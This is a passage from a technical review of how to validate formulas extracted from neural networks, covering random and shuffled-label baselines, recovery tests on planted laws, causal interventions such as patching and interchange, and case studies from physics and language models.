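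Each word enters an untrained network as its own random vector, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for a probe to recognise words such as "terrible". Training therefore isn't needed to explain the probe's accuracy, although trained BERT may still use sentiment.

The second experiment predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, on 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of trained BERT beat the untrained networks. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already available in the word vectors.

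In the third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies of the model kept the trained embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. The random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did better, and by the last layer they were about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. With 100 null runs, the p-value can't go below 0.0099 however large the gap is, so the researcher should also report the gap, both in standard deviations and in R². The R² gap is needed because untrained networks vary so little here that even a small improvement is many standard deviations.

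The same baseline would apply to a formula search with latitude as its target. Most of an R² of 0.4 would come from the embeddings, so that score alone would not show that the network had computed geographic information.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, stands for one concept. In a common test, a language model describes a latent after seeing texts where it is active. Researchers then check whether the description can be used to pick out the words in other texts that activate the latent.

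Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained networks with three randomised versions: the weights before training, new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and new random weights of that kind combined with the trained embeddings. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores of the trained and randomised networks overlapped.

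They also ran a control that fed the trained network fresh Gaussian noise in place of each word's vector, so the same word had a different vector every time. This control scored close to chance. If it had been the only control, both the trained and the random networks would have passed easily. A Gaussian control can therefore make a result look like a product of training when it only requires each word to have a consistent vector.

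The descriptions of the random networks were often true. In one network with its initial weights, a latent responded to the word "trainers", and most latents in the random networks responded to just one or a few words. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may faithfully represent the simple computation of a random network. They also measured how many different words activate each latent, and found that this number was higher in later layers only in the trained networks.

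Subtracting each word's average activation before the search may therefore give a better score, because a formula then gets no credit for recognising the current word. An untrained network with attention is still a necessary baseline because it mixes in earlier words, but the subtraction should make it easier to distinguish from a trained one.

Other studies found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. The gap was wider for small models in their own tests. They also found that random weights with the trained network's mean and variance usually gave results closer to the trained network's than its initial weights did. Because a result may differ clearly from one untrained baseline but not another,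 researchers should report which one they used.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some components at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on description quality (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

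One of the baselines is less random than it sounds. It keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so training can still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. Of two others, one keeps the directions completely fixed, and the other does the same for the weights that decide when each latent is active. Since an edit can work even on a partly random SAE, a formula search also needs a baseline for its successful interventions.

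Each of these SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so 99 null runs would take about 1,200 GPU-hours. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds for their repeated comparisons. Three seeds are enough to show that the scores are close, but three null runs can't give a p-value below 0.25.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

A trained network differs from an untrained one both because it has learned the task and because training on almost any data makes some weights grow and others shrink. These weight changes alone may change which formulas fit. To separate the two effects, a researcher can train the same architecture on the same inputs with the answers shuffled, as Adebayo and colleagues did in their tests of saliency maps.

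A network can learn to predict the force between two particles from their positions. If the researcher shuffles the forces among the training examples, a large enough network can still memorise them, but there is no law to learn. If a formula search finds the distance r in the hidden units of both networks, learning the law doesn't explain why r is there. If the search finds r only in the network trained on the correct forces, that is better evidence that r comes from learning the law than finding r in that network but not in an untrained one.

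The researcher has to check that the second network memorised its answers. If it instead always predicts the average force, its hidden units may be nearly constant, and almost any trained network would beat it.

Each sample from this null requires a new training run. A network that trains in ten minutes can be retrained 99 times in less than a day, but retraining a large language model even once is infeasible. Shuffling is also harder to define for a language model, because the answers to be shuffled are the next words of the text, which become inputs one step later.

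## Testing the method on networks with a known law

A null run measures how often the method reports a formula when there is none to find, but not how often it finds a formula that is there. A search that always returned a constant would pass every null run but miss every real law. The researcher therefore also needs to test the method on cases with a known answer. They build a known formula, the planted law, into a network or its data, run the whole method as if they didn't know the formula, and check whether the method returns it. The recovery rate is the share of planted laws that the method returns.

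How far to trust a formula depends on both the recovery rate and the rate at which the method reports formulas in null runs. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 neurons, of which 100 follow a short formula, and the method reports a formula in 5% of null runs. It should then report about 45 spurious formulas among the other 900 neurons. It should also find 60 correct formulas if its recovery rate is 60%, but only 10 if the rate is 10%, in which case about four-fifths of its results would be wrong.

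### Three ways to plant a law

The simplest design is to train a network on data from a known formula and then search the network for that formula. The test is realistic because the weights are as messy as those of any trained network. But the researcher knows only which formula generated the data, and the network may have learned something else.

Researchers can test the method on a compiled network, whose weights are translated directly from readable code instead of learned in training. They therefore know what every component computes. *Tracr* (2023) describes a program that does this for transformers. Compiled networks are less efficient and less realistic than trained transformers, though, and more limited in what they can express. *Tracr* notes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

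As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to implement circuits that Tracr generated. A circuit is the set of components that performs a particular task. Training a network to implement a specific circuit can fail. One training method, SIIT, produced networks that implemented the circuits correctly, but another, IIT, did not.

Researchers can use the collection to distinguish better methods from worse ones. ACDC, a program that looks for circuits automatically, identified the true circuits substantially better than another method, Subnetwork Probing. But each network runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model has many subtasks, so a method that succeeds on these networks may still fail on a language model. A method that fails even on these networks will probably fail on a language model too.

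The third design adds a known function to real activations. Take the neuron in the running example, with its activations scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The researcher first shuffles whole documents, as in a null run, so that the activations a no longer have any relation to the inputs. If g is the value of the planted formula, scaled in the same way, the new target is

√s × g + √(1 − s) × a

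The planted law then accounts for a share s of the variance. The remaining variance keeps the real neuron's outliers and the similarity between tokens in the same document. With an effective sample size of 127, the method should be unable to recover an eight-node law until s is at least 0.22, the threshold calculated earlier.

This design tests the search and the selection rule but not the choice of component or coordinates, because the researcher adds the law to a list of recorded numbers. Adding g along a random direction in a whole layer's activations tests the choice of direction as well.

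### The law in the data and the law in the network

A network trained on data from a known law may not compute that law. Consider a ReLU network trained on y = x² for x between −1 and 1, whose output is made of connected straight segments. If the segments meet the curve at x-intervals of 0.2, the network is never off by more than 0.01 in that range, but at x = 3 it gives 4.6 instead of 9. A search that returns x² has recovered the law in the data, but x² only approximates what the network computes, and only over a limited range.

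A network may also solve its task without learning the planted law. Patel and Wetzel trained networks to recognise when two matrices differ only by a change of coordinates, which preserves both the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the determinant. The networks tended to learn the trace. To make a network learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel had to give all the matrices in each comparison the same trace. If a researcher had planted the determinant in the original data, they might have blamed the search for missing it, even though the network did not need to compute it.

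When a search fails on a network trained on data from a known law, the search may have missed the law or the network may not have learned it. Using a compiled network or an added function rules out the second explanation, because the researcher knows the computation itself.

### Forces recovered from graph networks

In the best-known test of this kind, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks to predict the acceleration of each particle in simulations of four or eight particles (*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*). One part of each network computes messages between pairs of particles, and another handles the sum of those messages. The simulation fixes the force between each pair, but the training data contain only the accelerations.

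The structure of the network makes the search feasible. If there are a billion candidates for the pairwise function and another billion for the function applied to the sum, a search on the raw data would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Searching the two parts of the trained network separately covers only two billion candidates.

Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions. The standard network had messages of 100 numbers. The bottleneck network had only as many numbers as the space has dimensions, two or three. The other two also had 100, but one (L1) penalised the messages' absolute values and the other (KL) penalised departures from a standard normal distribution. For each version, they took the two or three message components that varied most (or, for KL, departed most from that distribution) and fitted each with a weighted sum of the true force components. These are the R² values in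 two dimensions:

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |

The bottleneck matters because the earlier argument that messages are linear mixtures of the forces holds only if the network's mapping from messages to acceleration can be inverted. This mapping is usually invertible when the message and the acceleration each have two components. When the message has 100 components, many different messages give the same acceleration, so a single component need not resemble a force.

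Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four forces in two dimensions and added a fifth version, pruning. It starts with 100 components and gradually switches off those that vary least, finishing 65% of the way through training. They present pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the right number of components in advance, although they also describe pruning until the number matches the system's dimension. They then ran PySR on two message components from each network.

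| Network | Messages with the right form (of 8) | Forces with both messages right (of 4) | Prediction error, springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Bottleneck | 8 | 4 | 0.16 |
| L1 | 6 | 2 | 0.20 |
| KL | 4 | 2 | 7.29 |
| Pruning | 8 | 4 | 0.23 |

The standard network's only success is doubtful, because both of its spring messages contain only Δy and so together can't give the force along the x axis. Yet it predicts almost as well as the pruned network. The KL network's prediction error on springs is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the accelerations (about 7.5), but both of its spring messages have the right form. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a search will find the law in a network's messages.

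Most networks that people want to interpret are closer to the standard version than to the bottleneck version. Tan and colleagues also gave the search inputs that may not be available in a real case: Δx, Δy and the distance r, including the constant of 0.01 that the simulation adds to r. Building r from the positions would have been difficult because the operators didn't include a square root.

The results also show that the formula a network uses can differ from the law that generated its data. For the 1/r and 1/r² forces, the recovered messages leave out the mass of the particle that receives them. The force between two particles is proportional to m₁ × m₂, but the acceleration of the first depends on only one mass, m₂. The network can add up forces and divide by m₁, or add up accelerations directly, and its predictions will be the same. The earlier argument allows both, because the linear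 mixture may differ from one receiving particle to another. Requiring the formula to contain m₁ would therefore mean rejecting a correct description of the network.

The fit can also show a gap between the network and the true law. When the search was run on one message of the pruned network for the 1/r² force, the loss fell gradually from 0.0888 for a constant to 0.0128 for the chosen formula, whereas an exact formula would have brought it almost to zero. The network had probably learned only an approximation to the law, so no formula for the true force could have matched it exactly.

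### Programs and invariants

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python programs, on 62 known algorithms, and it failed to recover 30 of them. They had left out every task on which their networks fell short of 100% accuracy, so the failures can't come from networks that never learned the task. They also looked for the smallest network that could do each task, which probably made the algorithms easier to extract than from a larger one.

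Within several families of tasks, MIPS succeeded on the smallest cases and failed on larger ones:

| Task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Parity of the last few bits | 2 or 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Running total modulo k | k = 3 | k = 4 to 8 |
| Sum of the last few numbers | 2 to 7 numbers | none |

The last row shows that size alone doesn't determine the outcome. The sums in that row are linear, and the hidden states hold the recent numbers in a form that MIPS handles well. Anyone who tested only sums would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

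A task counted as solved if the extracted program gave the right output every time. Passing this demanding test is only indirect evidence that the network uses the same algorithm as the program, since two different algorithms can give the same outputs. For binary addition, Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a program-checking tool, to prove that the extracted program adds binary numbers of any length. The program keeps a carry bit, as people do when they add by hand.

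In their tests, Patel and Wetzel plant a quantity that stays constant. They use Siamese networks, which are identical copies of a network that process different inputs and compare the results. Each training example has three inputs. Two share the planted quantity (for example, they may be two measurements of one particle with the same energy), and the third comes from elsewhere. The networks are never given the quantity itself.

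Patel and Wetzel list the expressions found in twelve such tests. All are correct up to an invertible function, apart from small errors in two constants. For a particle with energy ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1), the search returned v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684). Doubling the true energy gives v² + x² + exp(x + 1.693), so the form is right and the exponential term is about 1% too small. The other planted quantities include angular momentum and the trace of a 4 × 4 matrix, which has 16 inputs. Most have short formulas, so these successes are weak evidence that the search can recover longer ones.

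### A known law that the search could not return

A planted law is also useful after a search on real data fails to find an expected formula. Stars and gas at the edges of galaxies orbit faster than Newton's laws predict from the visible matter. The usual explanation is dark matter. A rival theory, modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), instead changes the law at very low accelerations. If x is the Newtonian acceleration due to visible matter, MOND predicts that the observed acceleration equals x when x is large and is proportional to √x when x is small.

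*On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation* (2023) reports an exhaustive search of formulas with up to nine nodes, fitted to measurements of real galaxies. The best formula's description length was 58 nats shorter than that of a standard MOND formula. Only one of the top ten formulas became proportional to √x at low accelerations. On their own, these results look like strong evidence against MOND.

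Artificial data were then generated from the same MOND formula, with the same number of points, accelerations and error sizes as the real data. The search ranked fifteen formulas above the one that had generated the data, the best of them by 6.3 nats. All of the top ten behaved roughly like √x at the lowest acceleration in the data, but only two still did below it. Most also had the wrong constant at high accelerations, typically 0.64 instead of 1.

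So the search would probably not have returned the MOND formula even if MOND were true. The paper concludes that the data can neither confirm nor refute the theory, and that more measurements of the same kind wouldn't be enough. Astronomers would need measurements over a wider range of accelerations or, less effectively, with smaller errors. Desmond reaches a similar conclusion about the expansion of the universe, where the accepted law also ranked below simpler formulas.

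The MOND formula lost by 58 nats on the real data but by only 6.3 on the artificial data. A second artificial data set, which added the pull of surrounding galaxies, makes this difference less puzzling, because the same formula lost by 53 nats there. The formula that generated the second set lost by 130 nats, because its length of 59 nodes outweighed its good fit.

The artificial errors were also simpler than the real ones because they were independent from point to point. Points from one galaxy share an uncertain conversion from starlight to mass, so their real errors rise and fall together. The paper suggests that giving each artificial galaxy its own conversion might bring the results closer to those for the real data. Tokens from one document are not independent either, so a test that plants a law in independent tokens will make the law look too easy to recover.

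How strongly a failed search counts against a law depends on the search's recovery rate. Suppose a researcher thinks a law is as likely to be present as absent, and that the search never returns it when it is absent. If the search recovers the planted law in 90% of matched tests, failing to find the law in the real data lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%. If the search recovers it in only 10% of the tests, the probability falls to about 47%.

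### Measuring the recovery rate

One planted law gives one success or failure, which shows little about where the method stops working. A recovery curve plots the recovery rate as the problem gets harder. The researcher starts from a planted case that resembles the real one, then changes one feature at a time:

- **Complexity.** Plant laws of three, five, seven and nine nodes, since the size of the real law is unknown.
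- **Noise.** If the best formula for the real neuron has an R² of 0.6, start with s = 0.6 and then try higher and lower values.
- **Sample correlation.** Use the real documents, so that the inputs and the leftover activation vary as slowly as they do in the real search, then change the number of documents.
- **Dimension.** Offer as many candidate inputs as in the real search, including ones that the planted law doesn't use. If the real search also chose a direction among 768 channels, the planted search has to do so too.

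*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to search programs in general. It varies the number of samples and the distribution and range of the inputs, and it keeps its test formulas secret so that developers can't tune their programs to them. The paper reports that all known symbolic regression algorithms have trouble recovering longer formulas. An exhaustive search finds short formulas reliably, but its recovery rate has to drop to zero at its size limit. The recovery rate of a genetic search may start to fall much earlier, as PySR's failure on the seven-node normal density suggests.

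Twenty planted laws at each setting give only a rough estimate of the recovery rate. If the method recovers 15 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Testing four features at five settings each, with 20 laws per setting, would take 400 searches, or about 67 hours at ten minutes per search. If the researcher adjusts the method after seeing which laws it missed, they need new planted laws to measure the adjusted method's recovery rate.

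A formula should count as recovering the planted law only if it is algebraically equivalent to that law; a high R² is not enough. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that one can't distinguish x² from x² + log(x) using slightly noisy data at large x. At x = 100, the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, yet it may be the scientifically important term.

The researcher has to decide beforehand which differences to ignore. For a fixed neuron, these might be the order of the terms and errors of up to 1% in the constants. For a message in a graph network, they would also include an invertible linear mixture, and for gradient matching, any invertible function of the result. The rule can change the score. Tan and colleagues counted this message from the L1 network, for a 1/r² force, as a success:

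m₂ × (Δx + Δy + 0.435) / r³

This formula depends on r and m₂ in the right way, but a linear mixture of the force components would not contain the constant 0.435. When the Δx and Δy terms cancel, the true mixture is zero, but the formula still gives a nonzero value. It has roughly the right form but would fail a test of algebraic equivalence.

Tests on planted laws should count wrong formulas separately from searches that find nothing. Suppose that out of 100 planted laws, the method returns the correct formula for 60, a wrong formula for 15, and a constant for the other 25. The recovery rate is 60%, but one in five of the 75 formulas it reported is a false recovery. When the law is unknown, a researcher can recognize a constant as a failed search but cannot tell a false recovery from a success. The researcher should therefore report all three numbers at each setting, and count a wrong formula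 as a false recovery only if it passes every check required of a real result.

Planting rivals of the formula found in the real neuron also helps. For example, if the search returned x₁, the researcher can plant sin(x₁) on the same inputs. If x₁ covers only a narrow range near zero and a few percent of the variance is left over, the search will nearly always return x₁ again. The original result is then equally compatible with both formulas.

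## Testing the formula by intervening on the network

A formula can fit the recorded activations perfectly and still describe a quantity the network doesn't use, as in the earlier example of indentation and brackets. To find out whether the network uses the quantity, the researcher has to change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

Suppose a small block of ReLU units receives the number of open brackets, b, and the indentation depth, d, and computes

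a = ReLU(b) + 2 × ReLU(b − 1) + 2 × ReLU(b − 2) + 2 × ReLU(b − 3)

The network ignores d. When b is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, a is 0, 1, 4, 9 or 16, respectively, and the network's output is y = a/2. In the recorded code, b and d are always equal and take these five values equally often. A search for a formula for a could therefore return either b² or d², since both have an R² of exactly 1.

### Replacement, interchange and inputs out of range

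The simplest test is to replace the component with the formula, run the network, and measure how much worse it performs. The rest of the network has to stay frozen, because further training could adapt it to a wrong formula.

In the example, let the loss be the average squared change in y. Replacing the block with b² gives a loss of 0. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average of 6, gives a loss of 8.7. The best straight line, 4b − 2, gives a loss of 0.7, so even a linear fit removes 92% of the loss from mean ablation.

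Mean ablation tests whether the component matters. If y didn't depend on a, replacing a with the formula's output wouldn't hurt performance, but neither would replacing it with its average. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) notes that other components may take over when one is removed, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the network never uses the component. The researcher should also try a formula from a null run. If it performs nearly as well as the real one, the test is too lenient.

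Replacement can't distinguish b² from d², because they are equal on every recorded token. An interchange intervention can. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the state that carries one variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. They make the same swap in the formula and compare the outputs. Here the base has b = d = 1 and the source has b = d = 3:

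| Copied from the source | Network's output | b² predicts | d² predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Indentation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The formula d² fails both swaps. The straight line correctly predicts that y rises by 4 when b goes from 1 to 3. A swap from 0 to 1 is more informative, because the line predicts a rise of 2 and the network's output rises by 0.5. The researcher should therefore choose pairs on which the rival formulas disagree. A constant formula, the equivalent of mean ablation, predicts no change for any pair. A formula from a null run shows how often predictions match by chance.

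To copy a variable, the researcher has to know where the network stores it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as a choice of network variables for each variable in the algorithm, with a function that translates their values. The translation is known for the network's inputs and outputs, but researchers have to find and verify it for the variables in between. If a hook recorded the formula's inputs as they entered the component, the researcher doesn't need to search for an alignment. Otherwise, the researcher can write code with three open brackets and one level of indentation, or learn which direction in the activations represents b.

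The remaining test is to set an input outside the sampled range. At b = 8 the block gives 44, so y is 22. The formula b² predicts a y of 32, the straight line 15 and the average 3. Although the formula fitted perfectly before, its error here is 10, compared with 7 for the linear control. This error matters because eight nested brackets can occur in real code. The researcher should test several points, since even a null formula can land near the right value at one point by luck. At b = −3, the formula gives 9 and the block gives 0, but no text has a negative number of brackets.

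### Replacing MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Tan and colleagues tried replacement on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its 28 MLP layers (feed-forward blocks) takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. Because 1,536 inputs are far too many for a formula search, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each layer's input to 32 numbers and its output to eight. They then used PySR to search for eight formulas per layer, using 6,000 samples from Wikipedia text.

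They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln(P) over the tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and the original model scored 10.79. They ranked the layers by how much replacing each one alone raised perplexity, and replaced the least damaging first. One control skipped the MLPs. Another kept the original MLPs but compressed their inputs and outputs in the same way. These are the increases in perplexity:

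| Layers replaced | Formulas | PCA only | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Tan and colleagues correctly state that the formulas beat both controls at all ten numbers of layers they tested. The formulas and PCA reduce quality by nearly the same amount only for up to three layers. With four layers PCA's reduction is 16% larger than the formulas', and with ten it is three times as large. Tan and colleagues, however, state that the two reductions are nearly identical at most of the ten points, and conclude that the compression, not the formulas, limits quality.

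The claim that the formulas and PCA raise perplexity by nearly the same amount is more accurate when layers are replaced one at a time. The increase from the formulas is then within 10% of the increase from PCA in all but three of the 28 layers, and each method does better in 14. The worst exception is layer 1, where PCA alone raises perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas raise it by 1,982. One possible cause is a formula that gives huge values on inputs missing from the 6,000 samples.

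The argument about compression also assumes that no formula could do better than the PCA control, which is false if the formulas beat it. With seven or more layers, running the original MLPs on compressed inputs is even worse than skipping them, probably because the compressed inputs are unlike those the MLPs were trained on. Beating this control is therefore weak evidence that the formulas capture what the MLPs compute.

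The formulas do only 21% less damage than skipping for one layer and 52% less for ten. Some of that improvement may come from the average output, which reconstruction from principal components normally adds back regardless of what the formulas return. Tan and colleagues didn't test mean ablation, formulas from null runs, or a linear fit from the 32 numbers to the eight. The linear fit would have only 264 constants and would probably run about as fast. Without it, we can't tell whether the sines, exponentials and products in the formulas contribute anything.

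The case for efficiency is better, though limited. Replacing one layer saves 158 MB of memory and raises speed by 2.4%. Replacing seven raises speed by 18.7%, slightly less than skipping them does. Tan and colleagues say the versions with one to seven layers replaced lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their figures support this only for up to four layers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity (14.21) as the version with five layers replaced and is 14% faster, although perplexities are only roughly comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

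A researcher studying mechanism would also want to know about the layers that matter most, and this experiment replaced the ones that matter least.

### Patching compared with probes

Patching means replacing an activation with its average or with a value from another run. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) compared patching with methods that don't intervene as thoroughly. They looked for the circuit that produces each operator, such as sin, in NeSymReS, a transformer that reads data points and writes a formula one symbol at a time.

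A circuit had to meet three conditions. It had to perform within ten percentage points of the full model when everything else was patched, accuracy had to fall below 25% when the circuit itself was patched, and every component in the circuit had to be necessary. Of 28 circuits, 13 passed. One of the circuits for sin had 57 components. The model always ranked sin among its top three predictions when only those components were left intact, and never did when only those were patched.

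The choice of patch made a large difference. When van Breda and Acar patched every component with averages from inputs that used other operators, addition was still among the top three predictions 99% of the time. Because patching the whole network this way has so little effect on addition, patching part of it can't show which components addition needs. They recommend mean patching, which gave smaller circuits and passed more often, though they used only the other kind of patch for addition and multiplication.

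They then trained probes on ten components inside each circuit and ten outside. Accuracy was high even outside the circuits. It was usually somewhat higher inside, but the difference was rarely significant. So a probe can read information from components that the model doesn't need for the task. The model might still use some of those components, because a minimal circuit also leaves out spare copies of useful information. The circuits are also large, making up 40 to 78% of the model.

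Patching one component at a time also worked poorly. Van Breda and Acar ranked the components by how much each changed the operator's score, then started with a fully patched model and restored them in that order. Restoring the first 50 made no difference, and the model needed almost all of them to recover. They call this direct logit attribution, but that name more often refers to calculating each component's direct contribution to the logits without patching. Their result isn't evidence against that method.

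Effects measured one at a time didn't predict the combined effect in Qwen2.5 either. Replacing the ten layers separately degraded performance by amounts that add up to about 4.9, but replacing all ten together degraded it by 19.7. Someone with formulas for several components should therefore test them together as well as separately.

### Correcting a quantity that drifts

A formula can also guide a change to the network's state. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained DreamerV3, a network that predicts video, on videos of a frictionless pendulum. He compressed its hidden state to 12 numbers, z, and searched for a polynomial C(z) that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. C correlated with the pendulum's energy at about 0.97 in three trained networks, but also at up to 0.91 in untrained ones. The correlation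 alone is therefore poor evidence that training produced the relation.

C stays nearly constant while the network watches real frames, but drifts when it predicts many steps ahead without them. Bao corrected part of the drift at every step:

z ← z − α × (C(z) − C₀) × ∇C / |∇C|²

C₀ is the starting value of C, ∇C is the gradient of C, and α sets how much of the drift to remove. With α at 0.4, the error over 50 predicted steps fell by 2.9 to 3.5%. Random polynomials of matched size raised the error by a median of 54%. In networks trained on a damped pendulum, where energy isn't conserved, the search found nothing comparable, and the correction changed the error by only 0.5%.

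In two of the three networks, C did better than all 20 random polynomials, for a p-value of 0.048. In the third, three random polynomials did better than C, for a p-value of 0.19, and one of them cut the error by 22%. Random polynomials are an easy control to beat, because most of them push the state somewhere unhelpful. A polynomial from a null run of the search would be a harder control. Bao also measured the improvement on the same 52 trajectories he used to find C.

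The intervention is still better evidence than the correlation. It suggests that drift in C, or in something close to it, causes some of the prediction error. But the network may not compute C as a separate quantity, since any correction that keeps the state near familiar values might reduce the error.

### States that no input produces

Any of these tests can put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite work showing that such states can activate normally hidden pathways. Setting an activation to zero is especially risky, as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B showed. Replacing it with an average or a value from a real run is safer, but even an interchange can create a new combination, such as three brackets with one level of indentation. Where possible, the researcher should produce the same combination with a real text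 and check that the network responds the same way.

Patching along a learned direction can mislead even when both activations come from ordinary inputs. Suppose a component has two channels, s and t, and the output depends only on t. The activation (s, t) is (2, 0) on input A and (0, 0) on input B. Copying the whole activation from A to B doesn't change the output, because t is 0 on both. The activation's coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is √2 on A and 0 on B. Copying only that coordinate from A to B changes B's activation to (1, 1), and the output changes because t is now 1.

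Makelov and colleagues found this effect in a language model that had to work out which of two named people receives something. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry the order of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does carry this information, and confirmed it with further experiments, so they don't reject the method. Other researchers dispute their interpretation. One reply, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for steering a model, but not for claiming that a formula describes its normal computation.

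Copying the whole state is a useful control because it involves no training. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned direction moved the output three times as far as the whole state did. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part moves the output by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the rest must move it by −2. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so it picks out parts whose effects the rest of the state partly cancels. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect.

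A formula predicts how far the output should move, so overshooting counts as a failure. Researchers lose this advantage if they use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer, because a change three times too large can still produce the right answer.

### When several explanations pass

Interchange tests also become easier to pass as the alignment becomes more flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different states, so a sufficiently flexible function can recognise the input from the state and assign whatever values the algorithm needs.

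In their experiments, this worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. With a nonlinear alignment, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the same kind of task with two named people. Linear alignments came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem proves only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the alignments they trained did work on held-out examples of the same kind. It is safer to restrict the alignment before testing, for instance to one direction per variable, and to repeat the procedure on untrained networks. However, a network may store a quantity nonlinearly, and the restriction would then make a correct formula fail. Replacing a component avoids the problem if the formula uses the component's own inputs and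 outputs.

Several explanations can remain possible even when the alignments are strict. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their tiny XOR network. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, with the benefit levelling off at about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one. These networks are far smaller than any language model, and it isn't known whether the problem is as severe in larger networks.

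The same ambiguity affects formulas. The formulas (x₁ + x₂)² and x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² are equal for every input, so neither replacing the component nor swapping x₁ or x₂ can distinguish them. Only their intermediate steps differ: the first computes the sum x₁ + x₂, while the second computes three separate products. To choose between them, a researcher has to find an internal state that carries the sum, change it, and check that the output changes in line with the first formula. A researcher who has tested only the inputs and the output can claim to know which function the component computes, but not how it computes it.

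## How formulas from networks trained on physical systems were checked

Four studies of gravity show which of these checks researchers have used. Three concern Newton's law of gravitation, so researchers can compare their results with the correct formula. The other, the earliest, is harder to judge because nobody knew the formula in advance.

### A formula for the matter around dark-matter halos

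Dark matter clumps into halos, which pull in the ordinary matter that forms galaxies. After testing their method on simulated force laws, Cranmer and colleagues used it to predict a halo's overdensity δ, which is 0 where the density of matter is average and 1 where it is twice the average. Their data were the 215,854 halos in one simulation of the universe, with the density smoothed over a radius of 20 distance units (about 60 million light years).

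They trained the L1 version of their graph network, with neighbouring halos in place of particles. Only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably, so the search didn't have to untangle a mixture. They searched for one formula for the message and another for the step that turns the summed messages into δ. Together these give

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃ × Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ × rᵢⱼ)^C₇), where j runs over the other halos

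Here Mᵢ is the halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants that they refitted to the training data. The formula's average absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand and 0.421 for predicting a constant value. They don't say whether they measured these errors on halos outside the training data. With this many halos, overfitting seven constants is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though neighbouring halos are far from independent.

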